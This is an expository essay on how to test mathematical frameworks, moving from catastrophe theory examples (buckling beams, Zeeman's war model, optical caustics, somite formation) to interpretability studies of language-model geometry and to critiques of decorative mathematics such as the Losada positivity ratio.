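A buckling beam is easy to test because an engineer controls both the load and the compression. Zeeman traces this cusp to the work of Leonhard Euler in the 18th century. Like the squeezed card, a beam that has buckled upward snaps downward under enough weight. That alone doesn't establish a cusp, because a beam that breaks also gives way suddenly. The engineer can learn more from three further tests:

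- **Take the weight off.** A beam with two stable states stays buckled downward until someone pushes it up from below. A broken beam won't snap back.
- **Reduce the compression and add the weight again.** Below a certain compression, the beam should bend smoothly.
- **Vary the compression.** By the cusp formula, the jump comes at b = 2(a/3)^(3/2), so it moves from 2 to 16 when *a* rises from 3 to 12. Close to the point where buckling begins, four times the excess compression should therefore require eight times the load.

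Stewart describes a medical case that used the first of these ideas. Surgeons treat an overactive thyroid by removing part of the gland. About one patient in three then develops symptoms of an underactive thyroid, because the pituitary gland loses its ability to respond to a hormone from the brain. Fritz Seif of the University of Tübingen devised a measure of this response. In 422 measurements, the measure had two common values at some hormone levels and only one at others.

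Seif took this as a sign of a cusp, which suggested a treatment. He would inject thyrotropin, the hormone the pituitary sends to the thyroid, until the response jumped to its other state, and then stop. Stewart reports that this worked. The prediction was risky because a pituitary with only one stable state would relapse after the last injection. But Stewart doesn't say how many patients Seif treated or whether similar patients recovered without treatment.

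### Ambiguous drawings

The cusp model of perception is harder to test, because an experimenter controls the drawing but not the viewer's memory of earlier ones. Other researchers had already observed hysteresis with a single series of drawings ranging between the man's face and the kneeling woman. A cusp needs two controls, so Poston and Stewart proposed a two-dimensional array, which Peregoy and Stewart later drew on cards for their British and American students.

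The students first rated the cards in random order. The cusp that best fitted their ratings stayed in nearly the same position when the researchers divided the students into categories. Random order can show that a drawing has two interpretations. But hysteresis depends on what the viewer saw just before, so the researchers needed the forward and reversed sequences to detect it. The table converts the results of those two passes to the units of the worked cusp with *a* = 3.

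| | Switch as *b* rises | Switch as *b* falls |
|---|---|---|
| System stays in its trough until the trough disappears | 2 | −2 |
| System always moves to the deepest trough | 0 | 0 |
| Students | Late, as in the first row | Slightly above 0 |

Neither rule fits both passes. The good fit to the random ratings did not reveal this, because both rules are compatible with the same surface. An experimenter could test Stewart's explanation that the students had learned by showing each student only one pass, with half the students seeing each direction. If perception has two stable states, the two groups should switch at different drawings even though nobody has had a chance to learn.

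### Moving an activation around a circle

The equivalent test in a neural network is to move an activation along the claimed shape, predict the new output, and compare the result with that of an equally large move elsewhere. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) studied circles of weekdays and months this way. It used 49 weekday prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every day and every interval from one to seven days, and 144 month prompts built the same way.

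GPT-2 has these circles, yet its accuracy on both tasks was trivial. Random guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. So having the circles is not enough to do the tasks. GPT-2 might use them for something else, such as continuing a list of days.

In a model that can do the task, a researcher can replace Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's and leave the rest of the activation alone. "Two days from Monday" should then give Saturday. Substituting each of the six other days in all 49 prompts gives 294 such predictions, and a model that named days at random would match about 42 of them. Engels and colleagues made such interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and took the results as evidence that the models use the circles to calculate.

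The comparison move has to be as long as the move being tested. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday but 1.95 from Thursday. Its direction matters too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only about 2 percent of a random move's length lies in the plane of the circle, and little of it is likely to lie in any other direction the model uses, so almost any meaningful change will look impressive compared with a random move. A harder comparison is an equally long move in a direction along which real activations vary a lot, such as the one between past and present tense.

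### A ring or seven spokes

Even a successful swap doesn't prove that the model uses a continuous ring. The later layers could instead have a separate direction for each day and output the day whose direction best matches the activation. If the seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane, an activation moved around the circle will produce the nearest day at every angle. The answers will match those from a ring, even though positions between days have no meaning.

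*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers this possibility for weekday activations, some of which appear to lie between two days in ordinary text. These activations might represent something partway round the ring, or the surrounding text might have shifted all the days by the same amount. For example, if Monday is usually at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), a context that adds (−0.19, 0.39) to every day moves Monday to the midpoint between those positions, but it shifts Tuesday equally.

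To separate the two explanations, the researchers collected 49,678 web excerpts that ended in a weekday. They made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. In the example, this removes the shift and returns Monday to (1, 0). An activation that really lay partway round the ring would stay there.

*Spokes, not a Ring* also measures how much more sensitive the model's readout is between the days than at them. This is weaker evidence for spokes, because a model that has to answer with one of seven words must switch from "Monday" to "Tuesday" somewhere, and would probably do so between the two days whether the geometry is spokes or a ring.

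### Two accounts of addition

Researchers also disagree about how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that models store each number from 0 to 99 as a point on a generalised helix. One coordinate rises steadily with the number. The others, in pairs, give its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on these circles, like moving the hand of a clock.

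An example is 27 + 35. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 35 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, which add up to 223.2°, the position of 62.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had proposed a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), in which arithmetic comes from a collection of neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might raise the scores of all answers in the sixties when the two numbers fall in certain ranges, and another might raise the scores of all answers ending in 2. Both would then raise the score of 62, though neither adds the two numbers.

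Interventions support both accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points on the fitted helix, and the models could still do much of their addition. Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum, and accuracy fell. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 2 is responding to one part of the circle with period 10.

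A further intervention, moving the first number one place along the whole helix, might show whether a model adds angles or relies on a patchwork of rules. If it adds angles, the answer should rise by one, whatever the second number is. If it relies on rules, the move should fail for pairs of numbers that few rules cover. A researcher could try all 100 second numbers and look for any where the answer doesn't rise by one.

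### How Claude counts characters

Anthropic's study of line lengths, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), has a fuller set of interventions. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without the visual layout of the page, so it has to track the number of characters. In the main example, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should predict a newline, the token that ends a line.

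The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. A linear fit to the activations also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed the curve.

They then intervened in three ways:

- **Removing the curve's dimensions.** This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. They compared it with removing the same number of random dimensions.
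- **Changing the count.** They subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
- **Changing the text.** They inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line. Some attention heads that normally draw on the previous newline then drew partly on "@@", and the newline prediction failed.

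The researchers tried "@@" because it marks positions in lists of changes to computer code, where a model may need to start counting from somewhere other than a newline. To see whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, they tested 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction mostly came from code, and the disruption tended to be greater when the insertion drew more attention away from the newline.

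The model uses the curve to detect the end of a line. It compares the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores on a separate curve. One attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a slight offset. This raises the highest cosine between matching points from about 0.25 to nearly 1, while a random head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. A single head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model uses several with different offsets. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be more.

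This is strong evidence that Claude uses the count, and good evidence that it uses the curve. The main weakness is that the researchers swapped counts in only one example sentence. They also list several things they did not study, including how the model handles documents with varying line widths.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in publicly available models, using 1,000 documents with lines of up to 150 characters. It found ordered curves in most of the models, but the strength of the signal poorly predicted how well a model broke lines.

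| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best linear fit to the count (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

Pythia-160m has a much clearer signal than Gemma-3-4B but breaks lines much less accurately. Part of the mismatch could arise because a linear fit may underrate a count stored on a strongly curved line. T-Tech made no interventions, so its results are evidence that the curve exists in these models, but not that the models use it.

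In the stronger models, the curve also completed one turn about every 155 characters, which is close to the line width. Since every document had the same width, the analysis could have produced this period by spreading whatever range of counts it received over about one turn. Wrapping the text at 80 characters and plotting the activations on the original axes would test this. If the period comes from the model, counts up to 80 should cover only about half a turn.

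### Changing the training data

A researcher can also intervene before a network has learned anything. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose an internal structure, work out which training data would produce it, and change the data accordingly. They call this the dual of interpretability, which starts with a network and works out its structure.

They first measure susceptibilities, which are the rates at which internal quantities change when an example gets slightly more weight in training. If dh lists the changes in weight and dμ the resulting internal changes, then

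dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To find the data for a desired change, they reverse the formula:

dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest suitable change in the data. Suppose each unit of extra weight on one kind of example raises two internal quantities by 3 and 1, and each unit on another kind raises them by 1 and 3. To lower the first quantity by 1 and raise the second by 1, a researcher would reduce the first weight by 0.5 and increase the second by 0.5.

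In their clearest test, a network had to learn which strings of brackets were correct. It could learn a nesting rule, which requires every bracket to close properly, or a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules fitted the training data perfectly because it left out all strings on which they disagree, such as ")(". Accuracy on the omitted strings showed which rule a network had learned, since it was near 1 for nesting and near 0 for counting.

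Because the two rules have the same loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. Wang and Murfet therefore added strings intended to raise λ for one rule or the other, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Not applicable | 0.310 |
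| With extra "almost nested" strings | Raise λ for nesting | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | Raise λ for counting | Fell for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

In the second row, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. In the third, more networks learned nesting, which was the goal, but λ moved in an unexpected direction. Someone who had measured only accuracy would have counted this as a full success. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the formula, which holds only for very small changes. The results still fit the broader theory, because in both cases the networks moved towards the rule whose λ had improved relative to the other's.

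Their other main experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters. They changed the training weight of tokens associated with induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns. With a weight of zero, these heads almost never formed. With a weight of two or four, they formed earlier. Networks given a weight of four also often had three induction heads instead of one or two.

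This is less impressive than the bracket result, because we would hardly expect a network whose training ignores repeated phrases to learn to continue them. A tougher comparison would use tokens that a person picked only because they repeat earlier text. If those worked equally well, the susceptibilities would have added little.

### How interventions mislead

Some interventions push a network into states that no real input produces. A straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 radii of the centre of the weekday circle, far from the points for any of the days. If the output becomes nonsense there, the reason may be that no such activation occurred in training. Setting activations to zero can cause the same problem. It's safer to move between positions that real inputs produce, or to change the text and let the network compute its own activations, as with "@@".

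A large change can also damage performance without revealing anything about the mechanism. Most of the 180 inserted pairs affected the newline prediction to some extent, so a moderate drop after inserting "@@" would have been weak evidence about the mechanism. A specific wrong answer is more informative than a general loss of accuracy. If moving Monday to Thursday's position makes a model answer "Saturday", general damage is probably not the cause.

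Gurnee and colleagues warn that removing the dimensions that contain a curve may also remove unrelated information, because several features can share those dimensions. They consider this less likely for character counts, because the model uses those dimensions on nearly every token.

Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error, making a useful structure look useless. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 that normally copied a name into the answer, and other heads did much of the copying instead. If either of two components can supply the answer, removing one changes nothing. The researcher then has to remove both, or give one of them a wrong value and see whether the answer shifts towards it.

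With these precautions, some results would clearly count against the weekday ring. If a researcher moves Monday to Thursday's position and the model still answers "Wednesday", even with possible backups disabled, the model isn't using the ring for this task. If the answers change but match the predicted day only about one time in seven, the move has disrupted the model without shifting its answers to the intended day. If the swaps succeed but real activations never lie between the days once the effect of context is removed, the researcher should drop the claim that the ring is continuous and claim only that the seven days are arranged in calendar order.

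## Ask whether the mathematics does any work

A successful intervention supports the claim that a network uses a structure, but it doesn't show that every theorem about that structure helps explain the network. Suppose a researcher shows that a model uses the weekday circle, then adds that the fundamental group of a circle is the group of integers, which count how many times a loop winds around it. The theorem is correct and applies to the circle, but deleting it would not change what anyone should believe about the model.

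This makes it decorative mathematics, which readers can detect with a removal test:

1. List the argument's conclusions.
2. Restate the argument without the theorem, keeping the other assumptions and any simple algebra.
3. Mark each conclusion that no longer follows.
4. For each marked conclusion, check that the theorem applies and really implies it.

If you marked no conclusions in step 3, the theorem adds nothing to the argument. If a marked conclusion passes step 4, the theorem contributes to it. For example, Shai and colleagues could not have predicted their fractal without the formula for updating beliefs.

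### The model of war

Isnard and Zeeman published their model of war in 1975, in a chapter that offered "modest examples" to social scientists. In his Strasbourg lecture, *Application de la théorie des catastrophes à l'étude des comportements humains*, Zeeman built up the model in stages that make the removal test easy to apply.

Let *x* be the strength of a nation's military action, and draw a curve showing how much public support each value of *x* has. The government tries to maximise its support. When threat and cost are both high, the public divides into hawks and doves, so the curve has two peaks. Suppose the government is on the hawk peak and people gradually change sides. The dove peak eventually becomes the higher one, but Zeeman expected the government to stay where it was, for five reasons:

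- It has to decide quickly.
- It doesn't know how much support a very different policy would have.
- It would lose face by reversing.
- Inertia makes a reversal expensive.
- Public opinion is too changeable to follow every time it shifts.

The government therefore makes only small changes that increase its support. It stays on the hawk peak until that peak disappears, and then suddenly makes peace. Zeeman pointed out that the argument works equally well with hawks and doves swapped.

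He stated Thom's theorem only after all this. In his version, if there are two controls and the government climbs a generic support curve, the surface of stable policies has no edges except folds and cusp points.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Without Thom's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Threat alone leads to strong action, and cost alone to weak action. | Zeeman assumed it. | Stands |
| A divided nation has two stable policies. | Zeeman assumed a curve with two peaks. | Stands |
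| The government makes peace late and suddenly. | It makes only small changes. | Stands |
| It also declares war late and suddenly. | The same argument, with hawks and doves exchanged. | Stands |
| Two nations with similar histories can end up with opposite policies. | Raising threat first leads to war and raising cost first leads to appeasement, so the outcome must switch somewhere between those two paths. | Stands |
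| The border of the region with two policies consists of folds that meet in sharp points. | Thom's theorem | Lost |
| Even if a policy has many aspects, they change together along one direction near a typical jump. | Thom's theorem | Lost |

Zeeman illustrated the model with the United States in Vietnam, Britain in 1939, Egypt in 1973 and the two superpowers in the Cuban missile crisis. None of these examples tests the conclusions that depend on the theorem. He sketched each nation's path across the cusp without measuring threat or cost, and he could have drawn similar paths without the theorem, across a border of almost any shape.

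This supports Sussmann and Zahler's complaint that such models use no deep mathematics. Their other complaint, that the models only restate that sudden changes happen, is less fair here. A government that always adopted the most popular policy would make peace as soon as the dove peak became higher. Zeeman predicted a delay and gave reasons for it. But the prediction comes from his assumptions about governments, so a political scientist could test it without knowing any topology.

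The calculus of a single fold, which doesn't require Thom's list of seven catastrophes, does improve on Zeeman's verbal argument. He claimed that the government's policy hardens as the public turns against the war, because the most lukewarm hawks change sides first. But the hawk peak can only disappear by merging with the dip between the two peaks, so it has to move towards the dip beforehand. In the earlier cusp example, with *a* = 3, the upper state falls by only 0.20 as *b* falls from 0 to −1, but by 0.53 as *b* falls from −1 to −2, where it jumps. A government might therefore escalate for years, but its policy should soften at an increasing rate just before it gives up.

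A historian could check that prediction, but would have to decide what to measure. American troop numbers in Vietnam fell for nearly four years before the ceasefire of January 1973, while the bombing of North Vietnam intensified as late as December 1972.

### Why an irrelevant equation impresses readers

Decorative mathematics would do little harm if readers ignored it, and *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether they do. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that researchers there were too impressed by equations.

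The participants were 200 American adults, recruited online, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research. Each rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One described food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other described how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects.

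On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The last column below is calculated from the reported standard deviations.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
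| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Eriksson counts medicine among the unaffected fields, but the experiment included only 16 people from medicine, too few to tell. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson also warns that the fields may differ in something other than mathematical training, and the experiment did not test training separately.

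Most machine learning researchers belong to the group that Eriksson's equation did not impress. But anyone comfortable with equations could see that it had nothing to do with the abstract. It is much harder to see when a correct theorem from algebraic geometry is irrelevant to a language model. An engineer who has never studied the subject might be as badly placed to judge that as the sociologists were to judge the equation.

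### A threshold from the equations of fluid flow

In 2005, Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346. They applied the same figures to individuals, couples and groups of any size. More than 300 scholarly works had cited their article by the time Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, worked out where the lower figure came from:

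1. Losada had studied 60 business teams of eight people. He counted statistical links between the members' behaviour and called the total "connectivity". It averaged 32 in the most successful teams, 22 in the middle group and 18 in the least successful.
2. He set this number equal to *r*, a control parameter in the Lorenz equations, which are a simplified model of convection in a fluid. In these equations, steady flow becomes unstable at r = σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1). With the customary values σ = 10 and b = 8/3, that is 24.7368.
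3. Losada and Emily Heaphy converted connectivity into a ratio of emotions with the formula (r − i − 1)/b, where *i* was 16, the starting value in their computer simulation.
4. Fredrickson and Losada identified flourishing with the chaotic behaviour that occurs above r = 24.7368. The threshold is therefore (24.7368 − 17) × 3/8 = 2.9013.

The result depends on numbers that have nothing to do with emotions. One is σ = 10, which the meteorologist Barry Saltzman picked in 1962 as a convenient illustration. Brown and colleagues suggest that he might have picked 16 if people counted in base 16.

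| σ | Starting value *i* | "Critical" ratio of emotions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.15 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.40 |

Nobody had shown that emotions obey the Lorenz equations. As evidence for the connection, Losada noted that successful teams had a "buoyant" atmosphere and unsuccessful ones a "viscous" one. Brown and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a "sparky" team should obey the laws of electrical discharge.

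The upper figure has a further problem. Fredrickson and Losada apparently based it on the assumption that chaos ends when *r* is about 48, but chaos in the Lorenz equations continues, interrupted by intervals of regular cycles, until *r* is at least 200.

Without the Lorenz equations, the only finding left is that, in a group of college students, those who were flourishing had an average ratio of 3.2 and those who were languishing had an average of 2.3. That is some evidence that a higher ratio goes with a better life, but not that anything special happens at 2.9013. The threshold depends completely on the equations, so they are not decorative. The claim of a threshold fails step 4 of the removal test because the equations don't apply to emotions.

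Fredrickson later argued that the ratio was useful even without Losada's equations. Replying to commentators, Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) noted that one of them, Nickerson, agreed that there was no empirical evidence for any critical value.

### Mathiness and cheap proofs

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a similar problem. It borrows the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are related. Vague definitions can then hide flaws in the theory, while the theory makes weak arguments in the prose look stronger. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers. Steinhardt cites his own discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains", which had little to do with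 the algorithm he proposed.

Their best-known example is Adam, a method for training neural networks. The paper that introduced Adam included a theorem that the method converges on convex problems, where the loss landscape is a single bowl, but the paper was mainly about neural networks, whose loss landscapes are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but engineers kept using Adam because it worked well in experiments. This accidental removal test showed that Adam's reputation had never depended on the theorem.

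A computer proof checker would have caught the mistake in Adam's proof, but not the fact that the theorem was about the wrong kind of landscape. This matters more now that AI systems can produce correct proofs with little human effort. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, that same month, with a version for the proof checker Lean following a day later. When a theorem took months to prove, its presence in a paper at least suggested that the authors thought it mattered. An author who can get one in an afternoon has much less reason to leave out an irrelevant one.

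The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, raised a related concern in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). It wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video for each in which an author explains the work. The videos may show whether an author understands a proof, but an author who does can still be wrong that it applies to a language model.

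Making proofs easier to produce could also reduce mathiness. Authors often prove a result about a simpler case because the case they care about is too hard. If AI can prove the harder result, they have less excuse for proving the simpler one instead.

### What an analogy may claim

Thom would have objected that the removal test measures the wrong thing. In interviews that Solving for Pattern quotes, he said that people can't recognise an object without having a concept of it, and that science aims to organise facts in a structure that explains them, not just to accumulate them. On this view, a classification is valuable even if it yields no predictions, because people can use it to decide what to look for. Someone who doesn't know about hysteresis, for example, may never think to run an experiment backwards. The experiments on territorial fish and the thyroid treatment both began with an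 analogy to the cusp.

Thom judged his own theory by this standard. He conceded it had "foundered" as a sociological phenomenon, but thought its ideas had survived by entering the ordinary language of science. One example is "attractor", a term generally credited to him.

This is a good defence of using a framework to suggest experiments. An analogy used this way can be useful even if the final argument leaves it out. Although Brown and colleagues criticise Losada, they similarly accept that a modeller may guess an equation, as long as the variables are precise and the data are strong enough to show that the guess was right.

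The evidence then has to come from the experiment. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, for keeping its motivating analogy separate from its evidence. The paper compares dropout at length to sexual reproduction, but only in a section called "Motivation", so a reader who thinks the biology is wrong can still accept the results.

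| A researcher may say | But may not conclude |
|---|---|
| This looks like a cusp, so we tested it for hysteresis. | This looks like a cusp, so it has hysteresis. |
| These two systems show the same measured pattern. | The same mechanism causes it in both. |
| The framework led us to an experiment that nobody had tried. | The experiment worked, so the rest of the framework is correct. |
| We use this word for the quantity defined here. | The quantity has whatever else the word suggests. |

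### Crystals, lobes and a galaxy

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) organised *The Geometry of Concepts* around analogies. They examined the features that sparse autoencoders find in Gemma-2-2b, a Google language model, and treated each feature as a point in space. They looked for "crystals" at the smallest scale, brain-like "lobes" at a middle scale, and the shape of a "galaxy" at the largest. They say these "playful analogies" are "not meant to be precise", so it is fair to ask what they measured and whether it holds up without the analogies.

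A crystal here is a set of four concepts that form a parallelogram or a trapezoid. If the step from "man" to "woman" has the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", the four points form a parallelogram. If the step from "Austria" to "Vienna" has the same direction as the step from "Switzerland" to "Bern" but a different length, they form a trapezoid.

Li and colleagues first searched the autoencoder's features and found "mostly noise". They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of related words. In the earliest layer, the direction with the most variation mainly reflected word length, which distorted the trapezoid because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other names. The shapes became much clearer after they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups.

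Some of that improvement is automatic, because the method uses the labels. When there are more dimensions than examples, it can separate even randomly labelled groups. A stronger test would choose the directions using some word pairs and look for parallelograms among others. The clearer shapes are in the model's activations, so they are only indirect evidence of crystals among the features.

The lobes are the best-supported result. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same passages of 256 tokens. They grouped the features using only this record, then found that features in the same group also pointed in similar directions. One group was active mainly on computer code and mathematics. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above chance in a test that shuffled the groups based on direction, and 74 in a test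 that replaced the real features with random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 independent observations, even a weak correlation of 0.1 would be more than 12 standard deviations from zero.

The word "lobe" adds nothing to this finding and suggests things that nobody measured. Neighbouring cells in a brain share a blood supply, so a stroke can damage them together and leave a person unable to speak. This does not apply to neighbouring directions in activation space. A researcher could test what the mathematical features do by switching them all off and seeing whether the model gets worse at mathematics, but that would not show whether their closeness matters.

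The later word2vec study also suggests a simpler explanation. Features for code and mathematics might lie close together just because the words that activate them occur near one another in text. It would also be worth repeating the lobe test on an untrained network, as Heap and colleagues did with autoencoder scores.

Li and colleagues measured how widely the cloud of features, or "galaxy", spreads in each direction. When the directions are ranked from widest to narrowest, the variance falls roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12, −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. By that rule, the hundredth-widest direction has about 11 percent of the variance of the widest in layer 12, and about a third in the other two layers. They suggest that the middle layers may be compressing information.

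The difference between layers is interesting, but the comparison with chance is weak because the null hypothesis was a cloud that spreads equally in every direction, which almost no real data would match. The clustering measure is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues define "clustering entropy" so that a higher value means more clustering, but they describe the middle layers as both strongly clustered and low in clustering entropy.

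None of these measurements depends on astronomy, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the structure forms. Gravity and rotation give a galaxy its shape, so the name may suggest that a comparable explanation exists for the features. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, later authors confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. "Features that are active together" is duller than "lobe", but it describes exactly what Li and colleagues measured.

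## Decide whether a framework deserves more work

The prison study at Gartree measured its control variables badly, and Thom's theorem added almost nothing to the model of war. Neither failure shows that catastrophe theory was a waste of time. A framework is a body of mathematics together with the claim that it describes a given kind of system. Catastrophe theory applied to prisons and catastrophe theory applied to light are therefore different frameworks that share their mathematics, and a funder has to judge them separately.

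Researchers in every programme get results they did not expect, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested looking at how they adjust the programme in response. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what went wrong. Zeeman explained away the slow recovery with his remark about speculators leaving a falling market. Other branches of catastrophe theory did better by Lakatos's standard.

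### Bright lines of focused light

Catastrophe theory's clearest success is its explanation of caustics, such as the bright curved lines that form on a table when sunlight passes through a glass of water.

The derivation starts from the wave equation. When the wavelength is short, light reaches a point mainly along paths whose length barely changes if the path shifts slightly, because waves on neighbouring paths then arrive in step. This is Fermat's principle, and it supplies the function that Zeeman had to assume for dogs. Fraysse, Cours and colleagues (2025), in *Morphologies of caustics studied by catastrophe charged-particle optics*, write it for light leaving a lens as

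Φ = W(u, v) + C₃(u² + v²) + C₂v + C₁u.

Here *u* and *v* are the coordinates at which a ray leaves the lens, and W describes the lens's imperfections. C₁ and C₂ give the sideways position of the observation point, and C₃ depends on its distance from the focus. The rays that reach this point are those where Φ has zero slope in both *u* and *v*. There are three controls because space has three dimensions, so the theorem allows only folds, cusps, swallowtails and two kinds of umbilic, unless a symmetry in the lens makes the pattern non-generic.

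Near a cusp, Φ reduces to the formula worked out for Zeeman's machine, and the cubic equation gives three rays at each point inside the cusp and one outside. The machine's middle solution is a hump where the disk can't rest, whereas light takes all three paths at once, so a physicist doesn't have to ask how the system settles or whether it follows Maxwell's convention.

Optics also gets numbers from the theorem. The strength of the light at a point is proportional to

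√k ∫ e^(ikΦ) dx,

where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength, and the brightness is the square of its size. At the tip of a cusp, Φ is x⁴/4. Writing *x* as s/k^(1/4) removes *k* from the exponent and leaves a strength proportional to k^(1/4), so the brightness grows as k^(1/2). On a fold, where Φ is x³/3, the same step gives k^(1/3). Light with a wavelength 100 times shorter should therefore be 10 times as bright at a cusp and about 4.6 times as bright on a fold, while the brightness away from the caustic stays the same. A smooth change of coordinates leaves these exponents alone, so they hold for any lens.

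Fraysse and colleagues extend the method to electron and ion microscopes, where particles follow paths of stationary action instead of stationary length. Their photographs of caustics from light, electrons and ions look much alike. They also derive relations between the numbers that describe a microscope's imperfections, and hope to measure those numbers quickly from the caustics. Nearly fifty years after Berry defended catastrophe theory in *Nature*, the theory still produces results that might be useful to people who build instruments.

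### A clock and a wave in the embryo

Zeeman's best idea in biology was less directly connected to the theorem. A vertebrate embryo forms blocks of tissue called somites, one pair after another from head to tail, which later give rise to the vertebrae. The developmental biologist Jonathan Cooke had found that frog embryos made artificially small still form about the normal number of somites, each smaller. To explain this, Cooke and Zeeman proposed in 1976 that cells carry a clock that cycles at a steady rate while a wave of change moves slowly down the body. The clock would alternately hold back and release the wave, so cells would change in batches, and each batch would become a somite.

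A somite's length is then the speed of the wave multiplied by the period of the clock. If an embryo is half as long and the wave takes the same total time to cross it, the wave moves at half the speed, so the somites are half as long and their number doesn't change.

Tom Elsdale and colleagues reported early evidence in the same year. After a brief heat shock, frog embryos first formed several normal somites, then a disturbed stretch, and then normal ones again. This fits a wave that fixes each cell's fate some time before the somite becomes visible, because the heat would not affect cells the wave had already passed. The result was weaker evidence for a clock, because the heat could have disturbed some other process that the wave depended on.

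Isabel Palmeirim, Olivier Pourquié and colleagues found the clock in 1997. They cut chick embryos in half lengthwise, preserved one half immediately and kept the other alive a little longer. The activity of the gene *c-hairy1* differed between the halves, but the pattern returned after 90 minutes, the time a chick takes to form one pair of somites. Researchers later linked the wave to a gradient of a signalling protein, and found that the clock runs fast relative to growth in corn snakes, which have more than 300 vertebrae.

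Catastrophe theory helped Zeeman think of a good model, in which each cell changes by jumping at a fold and the wave marks where cells have reached it. But the prediction about somite number needs only the clock and the wave, and a clock is a cycle, which Thom's list excludes. Biologists could therefore confirm the model without deciding whether the cells really jump at a fold. Confirming it took them 21 years, far longer than most grants last.

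### The spruce budworm

The spruce budworm is a caterpillar that eats fir and spruce needles in eastern Canada. It is rare for decades, then multiplies enormously and kills large areas of forest. In *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems*, Dixon Jones (1975) sketched a catastrophe model from a few descriptive facts about the insect. Jones then examined a detailed simulation of the same forest, built without catastrophe theory in mind, and found the same basic structure.

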